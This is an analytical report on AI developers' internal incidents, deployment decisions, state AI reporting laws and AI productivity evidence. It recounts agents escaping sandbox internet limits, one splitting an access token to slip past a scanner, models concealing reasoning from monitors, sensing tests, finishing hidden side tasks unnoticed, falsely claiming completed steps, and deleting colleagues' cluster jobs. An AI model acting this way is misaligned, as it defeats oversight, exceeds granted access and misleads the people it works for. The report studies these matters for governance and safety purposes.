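On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The company had assumed that its models could not reach the live internet and that its monitoring would detect any successful attempt. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI acknowledging that the incident had exposed a gap in its controls.

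Detection was far quicker than in the summer, when nearly eight weeks passed between the first observations in May and OpenAI's broad response in July. In September, monitoring caught the agent about 15 minutes after it reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, staff were unsure whether it should have, and nobody stopped it by hand for about two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule covered the alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

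OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services. Its monitoring had rated some of these as less severe than expected. Mediafax reports that in some cases, OpenAI had assumed an agent had not got out of its isolated environment because it had failed to get the information it was looking for. In fact, the agent's requests had left the environment. This is very close to the error in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, because the harmless outcome made it look as if the barrier had held.

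OpenAI responded more broadly this time. It paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and abandoned the model involved, even though training had correctly penalised that model's behaviour. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of a safety statement that OpenAI published in November. The company also built a control system that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. This addresses the slow stop in September, but it still depends on someone giving the order.

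On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It described full safety cases, like those in other safety-critical industries, as an aspiration. The same day, OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent and "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Delaying a finished product is stronger evidence of changed conduct than issuing a new guideline, although OpenAI was under heavy public pressure and its executives were about to meet the US president.

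OpenAI also built an evaluation from the Hugging Face incident to test whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted scope. When it released GPT-6 Astra in early September, it announced that, without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. OpenAI seems to have taught the newer model something about this kind of situation. But the announcement does not give the number of runs, and the September failure, less than three weeks later, involved a different model in a different setting, so OpenAI had not yet applied the lesson across the whole organisation.

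### Rising risk at Anthropic

Anthropic also had incidents of unauthorised access during tests. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards, so Anthropic changed its conduct too, at least for a time.

In August, Anthropic reported that risks were rising. Its staff were "heavily" using Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company also said it would not be required to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

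A company that reports more risk and carries on has accepted more risk, but it has not necessarily become more tolerant of it. If its limit is 1% and its estimate rises from 0.5% to 0.8%, it can continue under the same standard. If its limit was 0.6% and it raises that to 1%, it has become more tolerant. People can tell these cases apart only if the company wrote down a measurable limit in advance.

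Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* links a delay of this kind to strengthening security. But Anthropic said it decided this independently of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If so, the delay is evidence of caution but not of learning from a failure, since a company can also become more careful because of test results, forecasts or outside pressure.

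### What staff believe

The main evidence about beliefs inside the two companies is the Axios report of 24 November 2026, which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal discussions. Daily Sabah attributes their concern partly to reward hacking, which in advanced models can extend to getting around safeguards. It also reports that the strongest internal models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. The debate about keeping future models internal had extended to whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the companies could solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Some also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

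OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Neither company, as quoted in the news reports, disputes that the concerns exist or directly answers the accusation about profit. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* points out that the Axios report does not name the employees who made that accusation or give any executive's response to it.

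Anonymous sources can describe things they would be fired for saying openly. But readers cannot tell whether these people work directly with the models, or how many of their colleagues disagree. Even if two dozen sources all worked at Anthropic, they would be less than 0.5% of its employees. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. News outlets disagree on how widespread the concern is, with Daily Sabah attributing it to "many" employees and Business Today to "some".

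Others have said similar things under their own names. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed. Their statements make it less likely that a few disgruntled people invented what was in the November report. However, both were talking about future systems, not about what any particular failure had taught them.

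It is even harder to say when or why beliefs changed. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said in August that the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in thinking about safety at the AI companies. The commentator Andrew Curran says views among people he knows changed in June, before that incident, and attributes the change to more persistent models and to abilities that staff saw in internal tests. Both could be right about different people. Without a survey from before the summer, nobody can measure the shift.

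There is strong evidence that OpenAI changed its stated policy, because it published new rules soon after the incident and tied them to it. There is also good evidence that it changed its conduct, since it stopped valuable work more than once, but this evidence covers only a few months and comes mostly from the company. The evidence shows serious concern among staff at both companies, but not how widespread it is or what caused it. For Anthropic, there is little evidence connecting a lasting change in conduct to a particular failure.

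### Telling learning from habituation

Writing about OpenAI's July account of its paused internal model, thezvi argued that "We have become numb to all this" and that people now respond to misbehaviour only when it gets in the way of a planned use. He also praised OpenAI for pausing and disclosing the details. However, a weaker reaction to a familiar failure can be reasonable. If a company has built a barrier that reliably stops agents from deleting files, its staff can worry less about the next attempt.

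A company could test for habituation by asking reviewers to judge incidents without knowing how they ended, since knowing the outcome misled Dillon and Tinsley's participants. It could also include old cases to check whether ratings have changed. Suppose reviewers rated 15 of 20 incidents as serious in March, and other reviewers with the same training rate only 8 of the same 20 as serious in September. If the safeguards in those cases have not improved, reviewers have probably become more lenient.

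An incident count depends on how well a company detects and reports incidents, as well as on how many occur. If 25 near misses happen each month and a company detects 20% of them, it records five. If it looks harder and detects 80%, it records 20, although nothing has become more dangerous. Staff may also report a problem less as they get used to it, so the count can fall while the problem remains. To interpret the count, the company would have to estimate its detection rate separately, for instance with staged incidents like those Anthropic used to test its monitoring.

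Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had failed to disclose an earlier incident in which its agents took over a page on a German wiki. Another agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal in June, and OpenAI discovered it only in August, during a review of past activity. California has since sued the company, citing 80 incidents and alleging that its culture puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Eighty incidents could come from a company that ignored warnings, or from one that finally searched its records properly. The dates of the incidents would help show which is more likely. If most happened before July and OpenAI found them afterwards, they are better evidence of its earlier practices than of its current ones.

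A company's repairs are more revealing. After July, OpenAI extended monitoring to more kinds of work and rebuilt parts of its research environment, rather than closing only the route that the agents had used. This suggests that it had looked for a more general cause. Even so, an agent found another way to the internet in September. A company that is learning should see fewer failures of the same general kind per million hours that its agents run, including failures by new routes. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to calculate that rate.

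A company's reason for lifting a restriction also shows whether it has learned from the failure. It may have tested a new safeguard, or three months may simply have passed without incident and staff want their tool back. On the day they impose a restriction, managers could write down what evidence would justify lifting it. They could still change their minds, but they would have to record the exception, and a growing list of exceptions would make it clear that the company was relaxing its limits without having learned more.

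Outsiders may see problems that staff have stopped noticing. OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems. These organisations did not experience the earlier incidents that ended well, which is an advantage when judging near misses. They may lose this advantage if they stay for years and get used to the same failures.

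## Deciding on wider access and release, and what must be reported

Each time a company gives more people access to a model, it has more chances to find the model's faults and exposes more people to them. It usually makes this choice at least three times: when it first lets staff use the model, when it widens access inside the company, and when it releases the model to outsiders. The company knows more about the model each time, but a mistake becomes harder to undo.

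### First access for staff

Before staff start using a model, the company can judge it from test scores, observations made during training, and whatever a small group of testers can find in the time available. Safety policies long paid little attention to testing at this stage. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised many of them for concentrating on tests before public release. Such tests come too late if an employee has already misused the model, a thief has copied it, or the model has sabotaged research. METR asked companies, at a minimum, to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

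Developers' practices still varied in the survey answers that the Future of Life Institute published in December 2025. One developer said that outside testers had finished their safety tests before broad internal deployment, and another said that its outside testers had finished only afterwards. A third said that outside tests for hacking, scheming and awareness of being tested had come before broad internal deployment. One company had no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployment, while another required the same risk-management effort as for external release.

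OpenAI answered that it would require extra safeguards during development for any model that had reached, or that it expected to reach, "Critical" capability, whether or not it released the model. It had no such model at the time, and it did not explain in its answer what it required before giving staff a less capable one. The rule for Critical models became relevant to Astra in August 2026.

Anthropic has given the fullest public account of a decision about first access, describing its 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview. Under pressure from testers, the model refused to steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive encryption keys. In one case it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of following it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It also sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it hadn't,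 or knowingly submitted wrong proofs. The team still recommended going ahead with first access.

The result on hidden side tasks arguably deserved more weight, because Anthropic was relying on monitoring to catch what the review missed. Anthropic later acknowledged that when it first deployed the early versions, it did not know how much risk they posed. It plans to repeat the review for future models, after rehearsing the tests on an earlier version and running more of them inside real agent tools.

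An attempt to steal weights would clearly justify keeping a model from staff, and so would finding that the planned monitors miss too much or that testers ran out of time before reaching the long sessions that worried them most. The company can also delay only the riskiest access, for instance by keeping the model out of coding agents for another week.

### Wider access inside the company

After a few weeks of limited use, the company has records of the model doing real work. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents with Mythos Preview, nearly all involving earlier versions. Anthropic's monitors found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. These were most common when the model lacked access it needed for a task or when a tool had broken. The model also very occasionally showed an employee confidential information by putting it on web pages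 that outsiders could open. The final version did this too, and Anthropic added technical barriers after finding out.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy that took effect in July, requires a public risk report every three to six months. The reports must cover any internal model that poses risks from serious misalignment or from automated research, including at least those deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses much greater risks of these kinds than the models it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

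Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide whether the company's plans can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with an oversight role. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, so people outside the company's leadership can also compare it with the public version. If Anthropic deployed a model internally between reports, it must also assess in the next report whether that decision still looks reasonable.

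Anthropic must explain an internal deployment within 30 days of making its judgement about the risk, but it may make that judgement well after staff get the model, so they can be using it long before the explanation appears. If the July policy had applied to Mythos Preview and Anthropic had made the judgement on 24 February, the first day of staff access, its deadline would have been 26 March. It actually announced the model on 7 April, 42 days after staff got access.

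In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the policy institute IAPS, Delaney and colleagues offer a clearer test for when to stop. They want a company to maintain a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It should cover whether the model is able to cause serious harm (means), whether it is inclined to (motive), and whether the company's controls would give it the chance (opportunity). If the risk from any of these increases, the company needs a new argument.

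This test does not depend on how much harm a failure did. OpenAI's long-running model was supposed to be unable to publish anything because its restricted environment blocked outside access. That argument about opportunity failed when the model got out and posted its contest results on GitHub, even though the post did little damage. OpenAI was right to pause access until it had better controls.

Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about ability to weaken first, as models improve, and arguments about motive to matter most in the long run. But they would accept internal use that adds no meaningful risk beyond what publicly available AI systems already pose. That standard can drift: if a company accepts a model 25% riskier than the one on sale, releases it, and does the same twice more, the risk nearly doubles. Anthropic's policy offers some protection against this. The company promises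 to acknowledge significant risk in absolute terms, and its board and trust must approve a report if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks other developers already create.

### Release outside the company

By the time a company considers external release, it may have weeks or months of internal records, results from outside testers, and reports from a few pilot customers. The outside testers often have the least time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5. METR had longer with GPT-5, receiving a first version four weeks before release.

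Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most serious risks. The list of testing times is incomplete because it covers only models with published figures, and its author compiled it with Claude's help.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company relied more on trends in performance and on staff reports of the model's strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic calls such reports subjective and "not necessarily reliable". Internal use therefore provides evidence of a model's capabilities as well as its misbehaviour, and that evidence may come from the model's keenest users.

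When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed, its policy requires it to publish how the new model changes the risks. Its regular risk reports must explain why the benefits justify the risks. Full outside review of a report is compulsory only if two conditions are met: the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to assess the risk. Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed that threshold, a question on which Cotra and Tadepalli disagree.

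Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, although the policy did not require this. The policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. Another company with the same policy and a stronger wish for revenue could have released the model without breaking its own rules.

A company has good reason not to widen access to a model if outsiders could use it for serious crimes despite its safeguards, or if staff have been containing failures that customers could not contain. It can also release the model to a small group first, as Anthropic did with its security partners. Anthropic warned those partners against using the model where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can later cut off access, but it can't undo an attack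 that someone has already carried out using the model.

### What a clean internal record shows

If staff use a model for two months without serious trouble, the company has learned only that it works well for people like its staff, who are few, skilled and mostly well-meaning. The public is much larger and includes more people who are unskilled or intend harm.

Users' skill at catching a model's mistakes affects how many of them do harm. Suppose a model makes 100 dangerous mistakes in internal use and staff catch all but 10 in time. If customers caught only half of the same 100 mistakes, 50 would do harm, five times as many.

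The number of responses matters too. At 10 million responses a day, Anthropic's figure of fewer than 0.01% of responses would allow up to 1,000 attempts to get around restrictions every day. The true number among customers could be lower, because they rarely give a model the permissions that staff do, or higher, because the figure includes only the attempts that Anthropic's monitors found.

Internal use is least informative about misuse. If one person in 100,000 would use a model to plan a serious attack, 10 million customers would include about 100 such people. A company with 5,300 employees would have a 5% chance of employing at least one, and background checks should make that less likely. So a company would expect no such misuse by staff even if its safeguards were useless. It has to test those safeguards by paying people to attack them. In Anthropic's tests of this kind, attempts to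 misuse Mythos Preview succeeded less than half as often as attempts to misuse Claude Opus 4.6.

A bad internal record can make a model seem less safe to release than it is. Mythos Preview could delete colleagues' jobs from a computing cluster because Anthropic had given it access to the cluster. A customer using a chatbot would not give it that access. Before treating a failure as a reason not to release a model, the company should ask whether the failure could happen when customers use it.

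Staff use is still valuable because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal signals and found that Mythos Preview considered this possibility, without saying so, in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The company thinks this rate is low enough, given its other evidence, for it to understand the model's behaviour reasonably well.

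A calculation supports that judgement but also shows how quickly the error could grow. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the test runs in which it does not suspect a test, and in none of the runs in which it does. If it suspects a test in 29% of runs, the measured rate is 1.4%, not far from 2%. If it suspects one in 95% of runs, the measured rate is 0.1%, which understates the problem 20-fold. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct this error and would make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

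Researchers can try to suppress the model's suspicion that it is being tested, as Anthropic did in one of its checks during the 24-hour review. Otherwise they need to watch the model do real work. If it misbehaves in 0.1% of tests but in 2% of comparable staff sessions, the company has learned both that the model has a problem and that the tests understate it. Internal use can also mislead, because a model that expects the company to monitor staff sessions may behave well in them and then behave differently for customers.

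### What state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, and Transformer reports that all three address internal use to some extent. The laws apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and place the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They focus on catastrophic risk, which New York's law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

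| Law | When it takes effect | What it requires on internal use | Who sees the information | Deadline for reporting critical incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A plan for managing the risks, and a summary of risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The public sees the plan; the Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries confidentially | 15 days |
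| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same as California | The public sees the plan; state regulators receive the summaries confidentially | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A few duties on 1 January 2027, most on 1 January 2028 | A safety plan, and a yearly outside audit of whether the company follows it | The public sees the plan and redacted audit summaries; the emergency management agency and attorney general receive the full audits | 72 hours |

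All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The final version of New York's law, which the governor signed in March 2026, creates a new office in the Department of Financial Services with the power to make further rules (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That office could eventually specify what the reports must contain.

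The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The duties that begin next month are to disclose who owns and runs the company and not to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits, but auditors will check only whether a company follows its safety plan and will not assess the plan's quality.

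As of December 2026, only California's requirements on internal use are in force. A large developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish required documents, making materially false statements about compliance or failing to report incidents, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law sets no minimum standard for safety measures, so a company that honestly reports weak safeguards could still comply.

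Transformer reports that a single AI science adviser at the Office of Emergency Services reviews the quarterly summaries, and that neither the office nor the governor can order a company to act on them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the summaries public, but legislators dropped that requirement after companies fiercely opposed it.

Congress could still change what the states may demand. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal law. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a pending House bill, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of the bill's sponsors released an outline of a revised version under which more protective state laws would remain in force,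 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text of that version was not yet public.

### Three gaps in regulation

Kwon and Casper examined the California and New York laws, the European Union's rules and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps that could let internal systems escape oversight.

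One problem is unclear scope. The California and New York laws require a company to review its safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, the length of use, or how much the company relies on the results. The proposed federal law would ban some deployments but defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company, so the ban could not apply to a model used only internally. The EU's AI Act probably covers internal use, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use". The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that commercial model development should not qualify.

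The rules are also written for a fairly stable product, but an internal model can change every week. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it and connect it to new tools throughout February. If it judges each change minor, it need not report anything until the next quarterly summary, even if the changes together have made the model much more capable. The EU requires a new assessment after a material change, but the company again decides which changes are material.

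Mythos Preview shows how much can happen between reports. If Anthropic had sent California a summary on 23 February, the day before staff got the model, the next summary would have been due in late May. By then, Anthropic would have retrained the model several times, and more than six weeks would have passed since it announced the model.

The third gap is in what regulators can find out. Internal models don't produce the complaints, news stories and independent research that released models do. The federal proposal would let officials demand code, training data and model weights, but they would have to know which company to ask. New York will require large developers to register, which helps identify the companies but not the models they use internally. The quarterly summaries in both states leave out the underlying test data, so officials cannot check whether a summary is accurate.

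Kwon and Casper contrast AI oversight with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it arrives. AI regulators mostly depend on what companies choose to report.

### How much to disclose, and to whom

Both of the main proposals for better reporting try to specify what the laws leave open. Charnock and colleagues would have developers disclose information in four categories:

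| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and their share of the company's internal AI computing |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, and how long they work without human direction |
| Safety measures | What monitoring is in place, and whether anyone has tried to defeat it |
| Governance | Which uses the company prohibits, who has access, and how it responds to worrying behaviour |

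They would start with four items that they consider useful and fairly safe to disclose: the behaviours a company monitors and its planned responses, large differences in ability between its internal and public models, the safety measures in place, and the percentage of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. That percentage is directly relevant to whether the company can still check its own work, so a fall from 90% to 30% would be a warning even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

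Delaney and colleagues organise their proposed reports around the means, motive and opportunity for harm, both for a misbehaving model and for a malicious employee. A company would report within 14 days if something invalidated its safety case, and every three months otherwise. It would have to present the strongest arguments against its conclusions and explain any evidence it left out. Their guide excludes ordinary errors, such as faulty code from a model attempting a task too hard for it. A regulator relying on the guide alone would learn about sabotage but little about whether a company was losing the ability to review its code.

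Charnock and colleagues would require a report after any significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days. They prefer regular reports to a section in each model's system card, because a company may use a model for research for months without releasing anything.

There are serious arguments for keeping some of this confidential. A detailed account of a company's monitoring would help an intruder, a dishonest employee or a misbehaving model avoid it. If the account is published online, it may also end up in a future model's training data. News that a company had moved much of its computing to internal research could lead its rivals to do the same. Managers may also avoid holding an inquiry if they know they must publish whatever it finds.

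Both proposals address these objections by giving the public a summary and keeping the details for regulators or trusted outsiders. Delaney and colleagues would put everything about employee threats in a confidential annex. This deals with most of the security problem, but the public must then trust that the summary is fair.

An independent reviewer can examine evidence that readers cannot see and tell them whether a report leaves out anything important. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a review of the agents they used internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about their use. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without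 human knowledge. It also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions. The companies took part voluntarily and could decline next time.

OpenAI's GitHub incident shows what different reporting rules would have achieved. The company published its account on 20 July 2026, at least ten weeks after the incident, so the incident happened no later than about 11 May. The table assumes that it happened on 11 May and that OpenAI noticed it immediately.

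| Rule | Latest date for a report | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | 14 May | No, neither law was in force |
| Delaney and colleagues, 14 days | 25 May | Probably, because a control had failed unexpectedly |
| California, 15 days | 26 May | Probably not, because the incident was not serious enough |
| Charnock and colleagues, 90 days | 9 August | Yes, and sooner if the pause counted as a significant change in use |
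| California's quarterly summary | About 11 August | Yes, but it might not have mentioned the incident |

Shorter reporting deadlines would have made little difference under the existing legal definitions. California's list of critical incidents includes unauthorised access to model weights, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to defeat safety controls. The lawyer Mackenzie Arnold wrote that even the break-in at Hugging Face seemingly would not have qualified under any of the three state laws.

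The category of deception is particularly hard to apply. In another incident, OpenAI's model got an access token, a kind of digital key, past a security scanner by splitting the token in two so that the scanner would not recognise it. Because the model also told the user what it was doing and why, a company could reasonably argue that this was not deception, though a regulator could reasonably disagree.

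OpenAI initially had a good reason to delay a full public account, because describing a flaw in its restricted environment before fixing it could have helped an attacker. But by 20 July it had been using new safeguards for several weeks, so this reason had probably stopped applying well before it published. Other developers could have used that time to check whether their own long-running models might escape in the same way. OpenAI could have sent California a confidential notice in May without creating this security risk, although the office receiving it could not have ordered the company to do anything.

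## Whether the findings apply to organisations that buy their AI

Most of the evidence so far comes from companies that build AI models. A bank or hospital that buys an AI product may get very different results. AI companies use new models earlier, pay less to run them and employ people who are unusually skilled at using them. They can also retrain a model that misbehaves.

### What AI companies have that buyers lack

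Early access lets AI companies get better results than anyone else can at the time. When Anthropic's researchers estimated in March 2026 that they were producing four times as much with AI, they were using Claude Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. If the rise was steady, an organisation that got each model two months later would have been at about 59% by then. A buyer can close this kind of gap if the company eventually sells an equally good model.

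Cheap computing mostly inflates measures of volume, such as agents' running time, lines of code and numbers of experiments. The median researcher at OpenAI used $600 worth of AI a day in August, for which a buyer would pay full price. If an engineer costs the buyer $800 a day, adding $600 of AI brings the total to $1,400, so the engineer has to deliver 75% more useful work for the spending to break even. OpenAI's heaviest users exceed $7,000 a day, but most buyers would set a limit well below that, because the engineer would have to deliver almost ten times as much useful work as without AI.

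Skilled and willing staff raise adoption, and probably success rates, because they know which tasks to delegate and how to describe them. In Codex, people can save instructions for a recurring job as a "skill" and share it with colleagues. Johnston and colleagues found that 96% of Codex users at OpenAI used at least one skill during one week in June 2026, compared with 30% of those at client organisations.

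Enthusiasm for AI is less common outside the companies that develop it. Platformer's *The AI productivity paradox* describes a survey of 5,000 white-collar workers, published in January 2026, in which 40% said they would be fine never using AI again. More than 40% of executives said AI saved them over eight hours a week, while two-thirds of rank-and-file staff said it saved them two hours or less. Surveys of an AI company's customers don't fully correct for this difference. In a survey of Claude users by Anthropic, about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, which make up only 4% of US employment.

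A company can gain more from a failure if it can change the model. When OpenAI's long-running model kept getting around restrictions, the company paused it, trained it further and built a new monitor. A buyer could have paused it and tightened its permissions, but would then have had to wait for the supplier to fix the model. Findings about how well AI companies learn from failures are therefore probably too optimistic for buyers.

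AI companies run into some of the same limits as other organisations. Palazzolo reports in *The Unintended Consequences of Codex's Comeback* that OpenAI's staff made so many code changes that some internal systems went down. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a report Anthropic published on its own staff, according to which the company's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. Buyers can expect at least as much of this work, since their staff have had less practice.

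### Adoption at OpenAI and at its customers

The clearest difference is in adoption. In mid-2026, nearly 98% of OpenAI's employees used Codex, according to The Next Web, compared with 17.3% of users at client organisations. In their paper, Johnston and colleagues say only that almost all active OpenAI workers used Codex each week. The 17.3% is a share of people with business accounts who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, so it leaves out employees who had used neither. If 60% of a client's staff had used at least one of them, Codex users would make up only about 10% of the staff.

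The real gap in Codex use is therefore probably wider than the difference between the two percentages. But the gap in the use of agents of any kind could be much smaller, because an engineer at a client organisation who works with Claude Code all day counts as a non-user of Codex, while OpenAI's staff have little reason to use a rival's product.

The gap may also be closing. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) notes that the share at client organisations was barely above zero in August 2025. Johnston and colleagues say that these organisations' use in June 2026 looked much like OpenAI's internal use in the second half of 2025, which would put clients less than a year behind.

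Buyers may not catch up automatically. Wharton's *From Asking to Doing*, in which a co-author's research centre summarises the paper, concludes that adoption depends less on the technology than on how well an organisation supports it. The gap between lawyers at OpenAI and those at its clients supports this, although organisations also differ in how much of their work suits an agent.

Johnston and colleagues compare agents with electric motors. Many factories first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept the old layout. They gained much more once they put small motors on individual machines and rearranged the floor, which took decades. If agents are similar, buyers' early results may understate their eventual gains. An organisation can change its software and review process faster than it can rebuild a factory, but someone still has to work out the new arrangement.

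### Output and quality outside the AI companies

High adoption does not show that an organisation gets more done. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), summarised by Johnston and colleagues, reports a field experiment in which workers got an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The workers saved time, especially on email, but the researchers found little evidence that the number or mix of the workers' tasks changed. The tool was an assistant rather than an agent, so the experiment is better evidence of what people do with saved time than of what current agents can do.

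The broadest evidence on coding agents comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared what developers produced before and after they adopted AI tools between 2022 and 2026. Each adopter was matched with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier, because developers who seemed not to use AI in the same week might have been using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

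| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The GitHub developers increased their line count even more without an AI company's advantages, but released only 30% more software. The two line counts are not strictly comparable, but developers can clearly write much more code without a similar increase in finished products.

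Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly AI output substitutes for human effort at the next stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, let A be the amount of AI output and H the amount of human effort, both starting at 1. The stage then produces

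(½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If H stays the same, doubling A raises the result by 21% and multiplying A by ten raises it by 26%. Increasing A beyond that can add only a fraction of a percentage point. A company that buys more agents without adding time for review and release would soon gain almost nothing from the extra agents.

The study was not randomised, so developers may have adopted a tool just as they started a busy project. The researchers checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. They also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had broadly increased since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet. Ordinary firms write much of their software for internal use, and neither the marketplaces nor public GitHub projects cover such software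 well.

Most earlier studies found gains of 15% to 50% on individual tasks, but they tested autocomplete and chatbots. METR's first trial found a slowdown.

Evidence on quality is weaker and comes largely from companies that sell tools for checking code. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, cites an analysis of 470 pull requests by CodeRabbit, which sells automated review. The analysis found about 1.7 times as many problems in pull requests written by AI as in those written by people. If a firm had 2.5 times as many pull requests, as in the GitHub study, and each had 1.7 times as many problems, its reviewers would face more than four times as many problems as before. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, so this is a warning about how the two effects combine, not a forecast.

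People who use AI also seem to work longer. InfoCom's *ActivTrak* (2026) reports an analysis, by a company that sells staff-monitoring software, of 9,140 workers at 467 firms between April and September 2026. Groups of AI users averaged 8.4 to 9.1 hours of work a day, compared with 7.6 for non-users. At the top of that range, AI users worked 20% longer than non-users, so a firm whose AI users produce 20% more each day may have gained no output per hour.

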